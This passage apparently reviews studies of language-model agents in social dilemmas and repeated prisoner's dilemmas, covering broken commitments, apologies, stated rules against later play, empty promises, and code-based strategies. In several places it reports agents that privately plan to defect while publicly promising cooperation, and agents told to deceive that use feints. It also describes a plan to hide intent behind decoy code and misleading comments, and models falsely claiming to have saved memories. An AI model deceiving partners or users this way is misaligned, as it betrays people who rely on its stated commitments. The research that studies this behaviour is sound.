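| Tragedy of the commons | 74.2% (86 → 71) | 53.8% (95 → 41) | 10.1% (31 → 7) |
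| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2% (10 → 33) | 61.9% (60 → 58) | 65.7% (98 → 70) |
| Public goods | 25.5% (97 → 5) | 19.8% (100 → 8) | 87.6% (89 → 90) |
| Weakest link | 15.3% (57 → 11) | 0.0% (0 → 0) | 25.0% (72 → 10) |

No model was consistently reliable or unreliable. Claude ranged from 0% to 61.9%, GPT from 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama from 10.1% to 98.6%.

Incentives explain some of this. Claude's perfect record came in the weakest link game, where an agent that expects the others to give full effort does best by giving full effort too, so Claude agents had nothing to gain from breaking their word.

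Shi and colleagues describe four patterns over time. Some rates stayed high throughout, such as GPT's in the diner's dilemma and Llama's at the bar. Others fell quickly, such as Claude's in the diner's dilemma, which dropped from 100% to 6% after one round and then stayed between 12% and 28%. Claude's rate in the tragedy of the commons fell more gradually. GPT's rate in the volunteer's dilemma rose from 10% to between 31% and 38% from the fourth round on.

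A falling rate of false announcements doesn't necessarily mean more cooperation. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents kept defecting but began to announce it. They averaged 2 points in almost every round, which is what they earn if everyone orders the expensive dish. GPT did much the same in the public goods game, where its average contribution in the last round was close to zero. Claude became both more honest and more cooperative in that game. Judging by its agents' average points, contributions rose from nothing in the first two rounds to about 2 of 5 tokens in the last.

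The paper's main finding is that most broken commitments were premeditated. Models broke commitments in seventeen combinations of model and game. The share of broken commitments that were premeditated was above 50% in thirteen of these, including seven where it was above 90%. The other four were GPT and Claude in the volunteer's dilemma, GPT in the bar game, and Llama in the tragedy of the commons.

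### Announcing the selfish order and making the cooperative one

The diner's dilemma with five players works like a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone earns 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. The expensive dish is worth 5 points more to the diner who orders it, but it adds 6 points to the bill, which the five split equally. A diner who switches to it therefore gains 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 points, whatever the others order. A lone defector earns 6.8 and leaves the other four with 1.8 each.

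GPT and Llama both broke nearly all of their commitments in this game, but in opposite directions:

| Model | Usual announcement | Usual order | Commitments broken | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Cheap | Expensive | 96.7% | 2.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Expensive | Cheap | 98.4% | 2.99 |

GPT agents promised to cooperate and then defected, while Llama agents announced that they would defect and then cooperated, earning almost the maximum possible group payoff. Both count as broken commitments, so the share of broken commitments doesn't measure how often agents defect.

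The paper doesn't explain why Llama did this. Self-interest can't account for either the cheap order or the selfish announcement, since ordering cheap always lowers the diner's score by 3.8 points and announcing a selfish order gives nobody a reason to cooperate. Llama 3.3 70B had shown a similar tendency in the April experiment, so the behavior may be common to this family of models.

The trust scores also reflected the accuracy of announcements more than cooperation. Llama agents gave one another an average of 1.07 out of 5, almost the lowest possible score, although they cooperated in nearly every round. A conditional cooperator that relied on these scores would have stopped cooperating with partners who almost always cooperated.

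### Groups of different models

In the mixed groups, one or two agents used a different model from the rest. Shi and colleagues report large differences in points in the diner's dilemma, which started in the first round and lasted through all ten. These are the results for a single agent that announced first:

| Single agent and majority | Points, single agent | Points, each of the others | Cheap orders, single agent | Cheap orders, others |
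|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama among GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | 31% | 0% |
| Llama among Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | 52% | 0% |
| Claude among GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT among Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT among Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | 66% | 97% |
| Claude among Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | 11% | 92% |

The paper reports only the points, but the shares of cheap orders can be calculated from them. The diners split the bill equally, so two diners' points differ only if one of them ordered the expensive dish, which is worth 5 points more. Each cheap order also raises the group's total points by 1.

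Shi and colleagues attribute the differences to incompatible interpretations of announcements. On their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and orders the cheap dish when the others say they will. GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding and order the expensive dish anyway. When Llama announced last, its points fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents, even though hearing the others first should have helped it. They take this as a sign that more information hurts an agent that trusts it.

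Other figures in the paper fit this account poorly. The GPT majority always ordered the expensive option and broke 79% of its commitments, so it must have announced the cheap option about 79% of the time. The Claude majority broke only 14%, so it mostly announced its expensive orders truthfully. If Llama had relied on these announcements, it should have ordered the cheap option more often with GPT than with Claude, but it did so less often. Llama also ordered the cheap option among its own copies, which announced expensive orders. A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order the cheap option whatever the others announce, and does so less often when they keep ordering the expensive one.

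GPT's behaviour also depended on the order of announcements. A single GPT agent among Llama agents ordered the cheap option in about two-thirds of rounds when it announced first, but never when it announced last. Its points rose from 4.15 when announcing first to 6.31 when announcing last.

When Claude and GPT played together, neither exploited the other because both always defected by ordering expensive. In the first round, about 90% of the agents announced cheap orders. The paper reports that by the fourth round both truthfully announced their expensive orders, and that their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 while points stayed at 2.

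Two reported results should be read with caution. With two Llama agents among three GPT agents, the difference reversed, and the Llama agents earned 2.85 points more than the GPT agents. That would mean GPT ordered cheap in about 90% of rounds and Llama in about 33%, the opposite of their usual habits, so the paper may have swapped the labels. The paper also describes the differences at the El Farol bar as below 0.40, but its table shows a single Claude agent earning up to 8.51 more than the Llama agents around it. Those Llama agents had usually announced they would go and then stayed home, which left the bar to Claude. They lost no points directly by doing this, since staying home always earns 0.

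### What a written plan can show

A high premeditation rate shows that the private text predicted the action, but not that the plan caused it, and Shi and colleagues call the rate self-reported. The prompt for the final choice includes the agent's own plan, so a model that tends to continue in line with earlier text may follow the plan for that reason alone. Removing the plan from the later prompts would show how much its presence affects the choice.

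The planning prompt may also encourage deception. The agent must state what action it plans to take and then, separately, what it will say in public, which suggests the answers could differ. Every prompt also includes an instruction to maximize the agent's outcome. In the tests by Pal and colleagues, a similar instruction turned several conditional cooperators into near-constant defectors.

Some of the deviations labelled impulsive may have been planned. An agent writes down both its intended action and how it will react to the others' announcements, but the classification uses only the intended action. Suppose an agent in the volunteer's dilemma plans not to volunteer unless nobody else offers. It announces that it won't, sees four others announce the same, and volunteers to avoid losing 5 points. It has followed its plan, but its deviation is classified as impulsive. This may explain some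 of GPT's low premeditation rate in that game.

### Apologies and compensation

Promises may matter more after a defection, when the players need to restore cooperation. *From Apology to Action* tested this between August and October 2026 with pairs of copies of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. The prompt gave an invented outcome for a prisoner's dilemma round. Both agents decided whether to apologise, with a message of at most thirty words and a reason chosen from a list. They then saw each other's messages and chose their next moves.

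GPT and Gemini nearly always apologised after defecting and rarely after cooperating. Mistral apologised even when it had cooperated and its partner had defected. In the thirty such cases where Mistral saw only the latest outcome, Mistral and its partner both apologised and then defected.

The next table shows how often the agents cooperated after one of them had apologised for defecting.

| Model | After exploiting a cooperator: apologiser | Its partner | After mutual defection: apologiser | Its partner |
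|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

Claude cooperated less often when it didn't apologise, in 41% of cases after exploiting its partner and 51% after mutual defection. Mistral showed the opposite pattern after mutual defection, cooperating in 94% of cases without an apology and 49% with one. The models chose whether to apologise, so neither comparison shows the effect of apologising. GPT and Gemini apologised so consistently that there are very few cases without an apology to compare.

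An apology may also add little to what an agent's strategy already calls for. A tit-for-tat player that has just exploited a cooperator would cooperate next, and its partner, if it also played tit-for-tat, would retaliate. Gemini's figures of 99% and 46% fall between this pattern and full forgiveness.

The study quotes several exchanges but doesn't count how often agents broke explicit promises. In one, a Mistral agent that had exploited its partner expressed regret and proposed cooperating, but both agents then defected. In another, two Mistral agents each proposed cooperation after mutual defection, but only one cooperated.

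Some of these failures look like confusion rather than deception. In the exchange where Claude proposed cooperating and then defected, its copy had proposed that both choose the option that was in fact defection. Each agent then made the move the other had suggested, so both broke their word, possibly while trying to accommodate each other.

A second experiment let an apologising agent take on some of its partner's penalty points. After exploiting a cooperator, the models used this option as follows, with thirty cases for each:

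| Model | Offered compensation | Average transfer | Both cooperated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

Adding compensation to an apology didn't reliably lead to mutual cooperation, even though a costly apology should be more credible than a free one. Claude pairs cooperated less often after compensation (21%) than after an apology alone (56%). Mistral agents cooperated in 18 of the 30 cases after paying, but their partners cooperated in only one. The payments were also somewhat artificial, because they only changed the penalties shown in the prompt and the experiment ended after the next move.

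### Words and numbers

If promises help models cooperate, messages that can state a promise should help more than messages that can't. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (October 2026) compared English messages with sequences of ten numbers that had no agreed meaning. In one condition the agents wrote the numbers to communicate, and in another they wrote them without that purpose. In a third the researchers inserted random numbers from outside, and in a fourth the agents could send no messages. The agents were copies of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 or Mistral Large, and the prompt described each as cooperative or selfish. They played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, either once or for ten rounds, and knew the length in advance.

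The effects on cooperation differed by model. In the last round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated more with English messages than with numbers when at least one agent was selfish. Pairs of selfish DeepSeek agents cooperated 18% of the time with English messages but at least 88% with any kind of number. Claude Haiku cooperated more with any kind of message than with none, and random numbers tended to help more than English, particularly when an agent was selfish. English messages reduced Mistral's cooperation.

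This is evidence that being able to make promises doesn't generally help, at least for these older or smaller models. It is weaker evidence about whether they keep promises, because the comparison covers cooperation rates, not what each message proposed. The last round is also a poor test of reciprocity.

Agents told to communicate mostly sent numbers taken from the payoff table, and 0 and 1 made up 82% of the decimal numbers that GPT-4o sent in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. Buscemi and colleagues also found that in one-round games, receivers' choices depended on numbers written by other agents but not on random numbers inserted from outside. Agents can therefore influence each other through messages that a human observer can't easily read as promises.

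### One move is not a rule

A player can follow any strategy and still keep every announcement. A constant defector that announces each defection keeps its word, and so does an unconditional cooperator or a tit-for-tat player that announces its moves truthfully. Claude and GPT came close to being the constant defector when they announced their expensive orders and then placed them.

Conditional cooperation in the diner's dilemma would require a rule that spans several rounds, but the agents' announcements covered only the current round. One such rule is grim trigger, under which all five agents order cheap until someone orders expensive. A selfish agent would follow it if the continuation probability δ were at least (6.8 − 3)/(6.8 − 2), or about 0.79. But the prompts didn't state the number of rounds or the probability of continuing, so the agents couldn't work out whether such a rule was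 worth following.

Agents sometimes state conditional rules without being asked. In the apology experiment, a Gemini agent that had just exploited its partner promised to cooperate and kept its word. The partner had also warned that it would have to defect too if the defections continued. The experiment ended after the Gemini agent cooperated, so the partner never had to carry out its threat.

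## Stated rules compared with later play in games with people

A game can show whether a player follows a conditional rule only if play continues after the player states the rule and the partner sometimes defects. Sakib Anwar and Konstantinos Georgalos ran the most direct test of this kind in *Playing Against the Machine*. Their 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model that OpenAI has since replaced.

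### One game, four treatments

Each participant played seven games with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and an 80% chance of another round. The researchers drew the game lengths in advance and used the same ones for everyone, so each participant played thirty rounds in total. Participants knew when their partner was an AI, and were paid in cash for their points in one randomly chosen game. The software reset GPT-5.2 before each game, so it had no record of earlier ones. Within a game, it had access to every past move and the whole conversation, including any rule it had stated.

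Three groups played GPT-5.2. One could not chat, one chatted once before each game, and one chatted before every round. A fourth group chatted before every round with another person. The table shows how often the human participants cooperated.

| Partner and chat | All rounds | First rounds | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 48.9% | 57.7% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the game | 84.1% | 91.5% | 84.0% |
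| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 84.7% | 88.9% | 82.9% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 76.3% | 82.8% | 80.0% |

Joint cooperation, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, rose from 45.3% without chat to 81.2% with a chat before the game. Dividing it by the participants' own cooperation rate gives how often GPT-5.2 cooperated when its partner did, which was 93% without chat and 97% with it. Chat therefore increased the participants' cooperation much more than it increased the model's tendency to cooperate when they did.

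Chatting before every round added less than a percentage point over a single conversation, perhaps because GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of nearly every game and rarely defected first, so there were few breakdowns to repair.

The first version of the study, from March 2026, concluded that people don't come to trust an AI as they trust one another. It had no human pairs of its own, so it compared its results with an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which cooperation between people approached 100% in the later games. Cooperation with GPT-5.2 stayed at about 82%. The human pairs that Anwar and Georgalos later recruited reached only 80% in their last three games, and the study's conclusion changed to say that once people can chat, they cooperate with the AI at least as much as with a person. No human pairs played without chat, so the study can't show whether chat helps more with one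 kind of partner than the other.

### Turning chat into strategies

To compare stated rules with later play, Anwar and Georgalos wrote a codebook with nine labels. Six name specific strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift, and punishing for exactly two rounds. The other three cover conditional rules that don't specify the response to a defection, any other rule, and no identifiable rule.

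The codebook classifies statements by their exact wording. If B is defection, "If you play B, I'll switch to B next round" counts as tit-for-tat, and adding "and stay there" makes it grim trigger. A promise to cooperate as long as the partner does counts as conditional but unspecified. A proposal that both choose A counts as no rule.

A short program applies the codebook by searching the chat for about 1,150 phrasings. Its only input is the chat text, without the treatment, the speaker or the moves. It ignores questions, so asking a partner "will you always choose A?" doesn't count as a promise to always choose A.

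To check the program, the two researchers labelled 200 conversations independently and then resolved their disagreements. They developed the program's rules on half of the conversations and tested it on the other half, where its strategy labels matched their final labels 87% of the time. The researchers had initially agreed with each other 77% of the time. The program's main error was labelling six of eighteen grim-trigger statements as unspecified, so it undercounts grim trigger.

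### What the model and the people said

The next table gives the share of conversations in which each speaker stated a rule. When players chatted before every round, each round's chat counts as a separate conversation.

| Stated rule | GPT-5.2, before the game | People, before the game | GPT-5.2, every round | People with GPT-5.2, every round | People with people, every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
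| Tit-for-tat | 51.3% | 3.7% | 51.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 17.2% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Conditional, response unspecified | 28.3% | 6.8% | 26.1% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 0.6% | 7.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| No identifiable rule | 1.8% | 79.1% | 19.6% | 96.9% | 97.0% |

GPT-5.2 stated a rule in 98% of its conversations before a game, almost always a reciprocal or trigger rule, while people stated one in 21% of theirs. GPT-5.2 threatened to punish defection in 95.5% of these conversations, compared with 10.9% for people.

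Nobody in the human pairs made a threat or a conditional promise in any of the 932 sets of messages that the program coded. These pairs still cooperated 76% of the time, relying mainly on proposals and plain promises, so it is hard to credit GPT-5.2's rules with the rise in cooperation. The model stated a rule to almost every participant who chatted with it before a game, so the study can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of chatting. A treatment in which GPT-5.2 agreed to cooperate without stating a rule would help separate the two.

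People's stated rules differ considerably from the strategies estimated from their play. Among participants who stated a recognized strategy before playing against GPT-5.2, about 25% stated grim trigger, but strategy frequency estimation assigns grim trigger to 56% of all participants in that treatment. The two percentages cover different groups, because most people stated no rule, and those who did may not have been typical.

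### Following a rule stated before the game

GPT-5.2's stated rules roughly match its play. In games preceded by a chat, tit-for-tat and grim trigger together make up an estimated share of about 90% of its play, and nearly all its stated rules were of these types or compatible with them. However, the estimated shares of the two strategies are almost equal, while the model stated tit-for-tat three times as often as grim trigger. The unspecified statements could explain some of this difference, and the two strategies are hard to tell apart when partners rarely defect.

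The study also compared each stated rule with the speaker's moves in the game that followed:

| Rule stated before the game | Statements | Rounds that matched | Games that matched throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 253 | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| Conditional, response unspecified | 161 | 97.3% | 93.8% |
| Grim trigger | 83 | 91.6% | 79.5% |
| Always cooperate | 33 | 85.8% | 75.8% |

These figures pool people and GPT-5.2, but the tit-for-tat row mostly describes the model, which made about 250 of the 268 tit-for-tat statements before a game. (The table leaves out 15 of them.) The study doesn't report GPT-5.2's own match rate for these statements, but the counts imply that it followed its stated tit-for-tat in between 89% of games (if every statement by a person matched throughout) and 97% (if none did).

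The always-cooperate row mostly describes people. They defected in about one round in seven after saying that they would cooperate unconditionally.

The 95.8% match between stated tit-for-tat rules and later play is weaker evidence than it seems, because only rounds after a defection test the rule, and with a chat before the game these were only about one round in six. If games with a stated tit-for-tat rule were typical, about 173 of their 1,092 rounds came after a defection. There were 46 mismatches in total, and if most of them were in those 173 rounds, the match rate there would be closer to 80% than to 96%.

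The study does report GPT-5.2 separately for games in which players chatted before every round. After stating tit-for-tat, the model made the move the rule required 390 times out of 436, or 89.4%. This is lower than the pooled rate for chats before the game, possibly because the model could discuss a defection with its partner before deciding how to respond.

### Promises and threats

Players kept the cooperative half of a conditional rule much more reliably than the punitive half. These figures come from the treatment with GPT-5.2 and a chat before every round:

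| Message contained | Situation | Cases | Next move fitted the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to cooperate if the partner does | First round, or partner had just cooperated | 423 | 98.1% cooperated |
| Threat to punish defection | Partner had just defected | 108 | 50.0% defected |

GPT-5.2 accounts for most of the weak follow-through on threats, although the study's conclusion presents it as a finding about participants, which is easy to read as people. GPT-5.2 made about 544 of the 558 threats in this treatment, and people made the other 14 or so. Even if all 14 of the people's threats were among the 108 cases, GPT-5.2 would have defected after between 43% and 57% of its own threats.

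The exact figure depends on how the cases are labeled. In the validation sample, there were 14 punishments in 23 cases (61%) by the researchers' own labels and nine in 19 (47%) by the program's. Both rates are well below those for promises.

The measure may also exaggerate the asymmetry, because it takes messages sent after the partner has defected and checks only the sender's next move. Suppose GPT-5.2 wrote that it would overlook the defection this time but retaliate if it happened again, and then cooperated. That move would match the message, but the measure would count it as a threat without a punishment. A fairer test would take threats made before any defection and check what the player did after the partner first defected.

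There is good reason to expect some leniency, because overlooking a single defection often earns a player more than retaliating. A player who retaliates only half the time can also still deter defection. For example, against a partner who otherwise cooperates but retaliates after half of all defections, always defecting earns an expected 145 points in this game, compared with 150 for always cooperating.

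In the human pairs, people cooperated after 84.6% of their promises to do so and in 78.1% of cases where they had made no such promise, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Many kept promises probably came from people who would have cooperated anyway.

### Long punishments without chat

Without chat, GPT-5.2's punishments lasted an average of 2.4 rounds and often continued until the end of the game. GPT-5.2 stated no rule in this treatment, so these punishments did not break one. They do seem inconsistent with tit-for-tat, the rule it stated most often elsewhere, which ends punishment as soon as the partner cooperates.

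The partners' behavior also explains much of the length of the punishments. According to the study, 40% of people always defected without chat. A tit-for-tat player facing one of them would cooperate in round one and defect in every later round, an average of 3.3 rounds per game here. Long punishments would be evidence against tit-for-tat only if they continued after the partner resumed cooperating.

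The strategy estimates take those rounds into account and classify 90% of GPT-5.2's play without chat, where defections were common, as tit-for-tat. Partners' repeated defections therefore explain the long punishments better than an unforgiving strategy does.

### Other games between people and models

People's willingness to reciprocate also depends on what they think they are playing. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had thirty people play three games of fifty rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no chat. The researchers told them that one partner was a person, one a rule-based AI and one a language model. In fact, GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, chose the moves in all three games.

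Participants cooperated 54.0% of the time with the supposed person, 47.7% with the language model and 47.5% with the rule-based AI. The gaps are small for a sample of thirty, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The overall rates also combine opposite patterns by gender, since men cooperated least with the supposed rule-based AI (42.4%), while women cooperated with it more (52.7%) than with the supposed language model (42.4%).

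When asked to choose between the two AI partners, 26 of the 30 participants said they had rewarded or punished the language model more often, and 18 thought the rule-based AI was more reliable. The same model played both partners, so these answers reflect expectations about the label at least as much as anything the partner did. The study measured the participants' play, so it offers little evidence about whether GPT-4 Turbo reciprocated.

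In a large online experiment with two-player economic games, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people became less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision. People may have reacted similarly in *Playing Against the Machine*, where, without chat, they defected in 42% of first rounds against a model that almost always opened by cooperating.

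Conversation seems to help in other settings as well. In *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov studied a thirty-round game with 100 people, as well as one-round games. They found that communication raised cooperation with a language model in the one-round games, but a single round can't show whether the model would have kept a conditional promise, because there is no later round in which to keep it.

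### Promises an agent has no means of keeping

GPT-5.2 could not have kept a promise about the next game, because the software reset it between games. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this an *empty commitment*, meaning that the agent promises to do something after its current reply but has no tools or software that would let it do so. Unlike a broken promise, which shows up only in later behaviour, an empty commitment is already impossible to keep when the agent makes it.

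They distinguish three ways for this to happen:

- The agent lacks the ability, as when it promises to remember something next time but has no memory between conversations.
- The agent will not be running at the right moment, as when a chatbot that runs only when the user writes promises a reminder tomorrow.
- Someone else would have to act, as when the agent promises that a colleague will call but has no way to contact one.

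Even when the right tool exists, the agent may promise a reminder, or claim to have set one, without calling the tool. Tang and colleagues count both as failures too.

The study tested four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on 293 requests, such as to remind the user about the rent or remember an allergy. The prompts didn't say whether the model would run again or keep any memory.

| What the agent had | Failed replies |
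|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to contact human staff | 23.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools. It usually declined or explained how users could do the task themselves. This figure warrants some caution because GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own. Compared with human labels, it judged the smaller models too harshly, but even after removing the likely false alarms, at least 31.5% of their replies without tools were failures. The failure rate also depends on the requests. Researchers wrote about half of them from templates, and these produced more failures than requests from real voice-assistant and customer-service data.

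Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. The table shows how each changed the four open models' failure rate, in percentage points, and the share of feasible requests they wrongly refused.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Wrong refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what the agent can do after its reply | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct it to use the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
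| Check each reply and have the model rewrite failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting works best overall, but it only removes the false promise and doesn't arrange for the agent to keep it.

The study's distinction applies directly to conditional cooperation across separate meetings, although the study didn't involve games. An agent that promises grim trigger needs a record of any defection for as long as the relationship lasts, and one that promises tit-for-tat needs at least the partner's last move. Without those records, the agent can't keep its promise, even if the model would readily follow the rule when shown the history. Adding a memory tool isn't always enough. When the open models had one, they claimed in 10.4% of their replies to have saved something they hadn't. An agent that did this with a promise to reciprocate would have no record of the rule when it next met its partner.

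## Strategies fixed in advance by code, public text, mediators or contracts

A model that chooses its moves one at a time can abandon its strategy at any point. GPT-5.2, for example, did not carry out about half of its threats to punish. If the model instead writes its strategy before the game and software executes it, the model cannot deviate from it. The result then depends on how good the strategy is and how much the other side knows about it.

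### Writing a strategy once

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had two now-old models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They asked for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three kinds of prompt. The default prompt described the game. The "refine" prompt also asked the model to criticize its strategy and rewrite it. The "prose" prompt first described a situation with the same incentives, such as a trade negotiation, and then introduced the game.

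The team collected 25 strategies for each combination of model, prompt and attitude. ChatGPT-4o turned them all, including Claude's, into Python functions, which then played matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

The cooperative and neutral strategies usually cooperated in the first round and then played much like tit-for-tat, while the aggressive ones usually defected in the first round. The table gives average points per round, with the player's attitude first. Only the last column includes noise.

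| Model and prompt | Aggressive v. aggressive | Aggressive v. cooperative | Cooperative v. aggressive | Cooperative v. cooperative | The same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 1.81 | 2.09 | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| ChatGPT-4o, refine | 2.20 | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose | 1.65 | 2.29 | 2.08 | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 2.99 | 2.07 |
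| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 1.87 | 2.18 | 2.10 | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 1.64 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.64 | 2.51 |

Aggressive strategies outscored their cooperative opponents in every comparison, but a cooperative strategy would have earned more against the same opponents. Aggression earned more only against another aggressive strategy, and only with the default prompt. In a tournament against eleven human-written programs, the cooperative and neutral strategies did well and the aggressive ones did poorly.

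With 10% noise, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points per round, and two players who always try to cooperate average 2.89. ChatGPT's cooperative strategies scored between these figures. Claude's scored lower than tit-for-tat would have, except with the prose prompt. This may be partly because many of Claude's strategies compared their running score with the opponent's, and a program that retaliates whenever it falls behind will also retaliate after accidental defections.

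### What selection favoured

Willis and colleagues then simulated populations of twelve players. After each all-play-all tournament, a copy of one player, chosen with probability proportional to its score, replaced a random player. This continued until all players had the same attitude. If attitude made no difference, the share of runs in which aggressive players took over would be about equal to their initial share of the population. The table shows how often they took over in 100 runs.

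| Model and prompt | One-third aggressive at start: no noise | With noise | Two-thirds aggressive at start: no noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o, refine | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |

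Without noise, selection worked against aggression in every case except ChatGPT with the default prompt and a mostly aggressive population. In that case, aggression was the best reply to most opponents.

Noise increased aggressive takeovers in nine of the ten comparisons. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because a defection could be mistaken for an accident. But noise also narrowed the differences in score. With ChatGPT's refine prompt, for example, a cooperative strategy's advantage over an aggressive one fell from 0.42 to 0.14 points when both faced a cooperative opponent. Smaller differences weaken selection and move the results towards the initial shares, which could produce most of this pattern even if noise doesn't hide aggression.

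### From words to code

The code determines the player's moves in these matches, and it may differ from the strategy's description. When a function had a bug, the researchers fixed it by hand if the model's intention was clear. Otherwise they discarded the strategy and generated another, so the final set may favour rules that are easy to program. They confirmed that aggressive strategies defected more often on average, but said they could not guarantee this for each one. The average also can't show whether a program forgives when its description calls for permanent punishment.

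A strategy written as code is much easier to test than a model's future behaviour. A researcher can run the function on any history, including ones with defections that would rarely occur in play, and see how it responds. The user can reject a bad strategy before using it.

Fixing the strategy in code also means that the model can refuse only while writing it, because the code then plays the match without consulting the model again. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for one of the original prose scenarios, in which academics could hide findings from a colleague. The refusals stopped after the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

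### Programs that the opponent can read

The players in these matches could learn about each other's rules only from moves. In a program game, each program also receives the other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such code. They asked twelve models whether each of 239 prisoner's dilemma programs from a public library would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates.

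The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with random strings. However, the question doesn't test whether a model recognizes reciprocity, because the correct answer is yes for always-cooperate as well as for tit-for-tat and grim trigger. A model could get every answer right without knowing which programs retaliate.

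Agents running on Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot, then played each other in a series of ten matches. For each match, an agent described a strategy in words and turned it into a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its own, and its program could read the opponent's current code during play. An agent could not change its program during a match but could write a new one for the next.

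The researchers gave each agent one of three goals: to maximize its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so using deception where it helped. All three types earned the most against the cooperative agents. The score-maximizing and deceptive agents moderately exploited the cooperative ones, but the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

GPT-4o classified how each program responded to the opponent's previous program. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. Deceptive agents tried to exploit opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints often. The labels probably make feints look easier to detect than they were, because GPT-4o also saw the agents' descriptions of their strategies, which opponents did not see.

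The programs used the opponent's code most in the first of the ten matches and far less after that. They also became simpler, settling on variants of tit-for-tat that responded to past moves. The agents still adapted between matches, and only about 10% of later programs showed no response to the opponent's previous program.

Removing code-reading may have removed a way to deter defection in round ten, the last round. A program that reads its opponent's code can detect a planned last-round defection in advance and refuse to cooperate, which a program that responds only to past moves can't do.

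#### A deception that didn't reach the code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used a second game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2. They reproduce one deceptive agent's full plan and program. The plan was to predict the opponent's next step and hide this calculation behind a decoy function and misleading comments.

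The finished program contains neither the decoy nor the comments, and it leaves the prediction in plain view. It also appears to simulate the opponent incorrectly, passing in its own coin as though it were the opponent's, so it would predict that the opponent will chase the wrong colour. An opponent who read this code would have learned more about the agent's intentions than the agent planned to reveal, and somewhat more about its competence than the plan would have shown.

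#### Which types survived

In a simulation of selection among the three types, score-maximizers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. Readable code therefore made cooperation possible but did not ensure it. All the agents used the same model, so the result is weak evidence about populations of different models.

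#### Recognizing a similar program

Exact matching is fragile, so in another experiment Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with *similar* programs. Pairs of agents that wrote their programs independently cooperated in 85.5% of moves over ten games of twenty rounds. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306.

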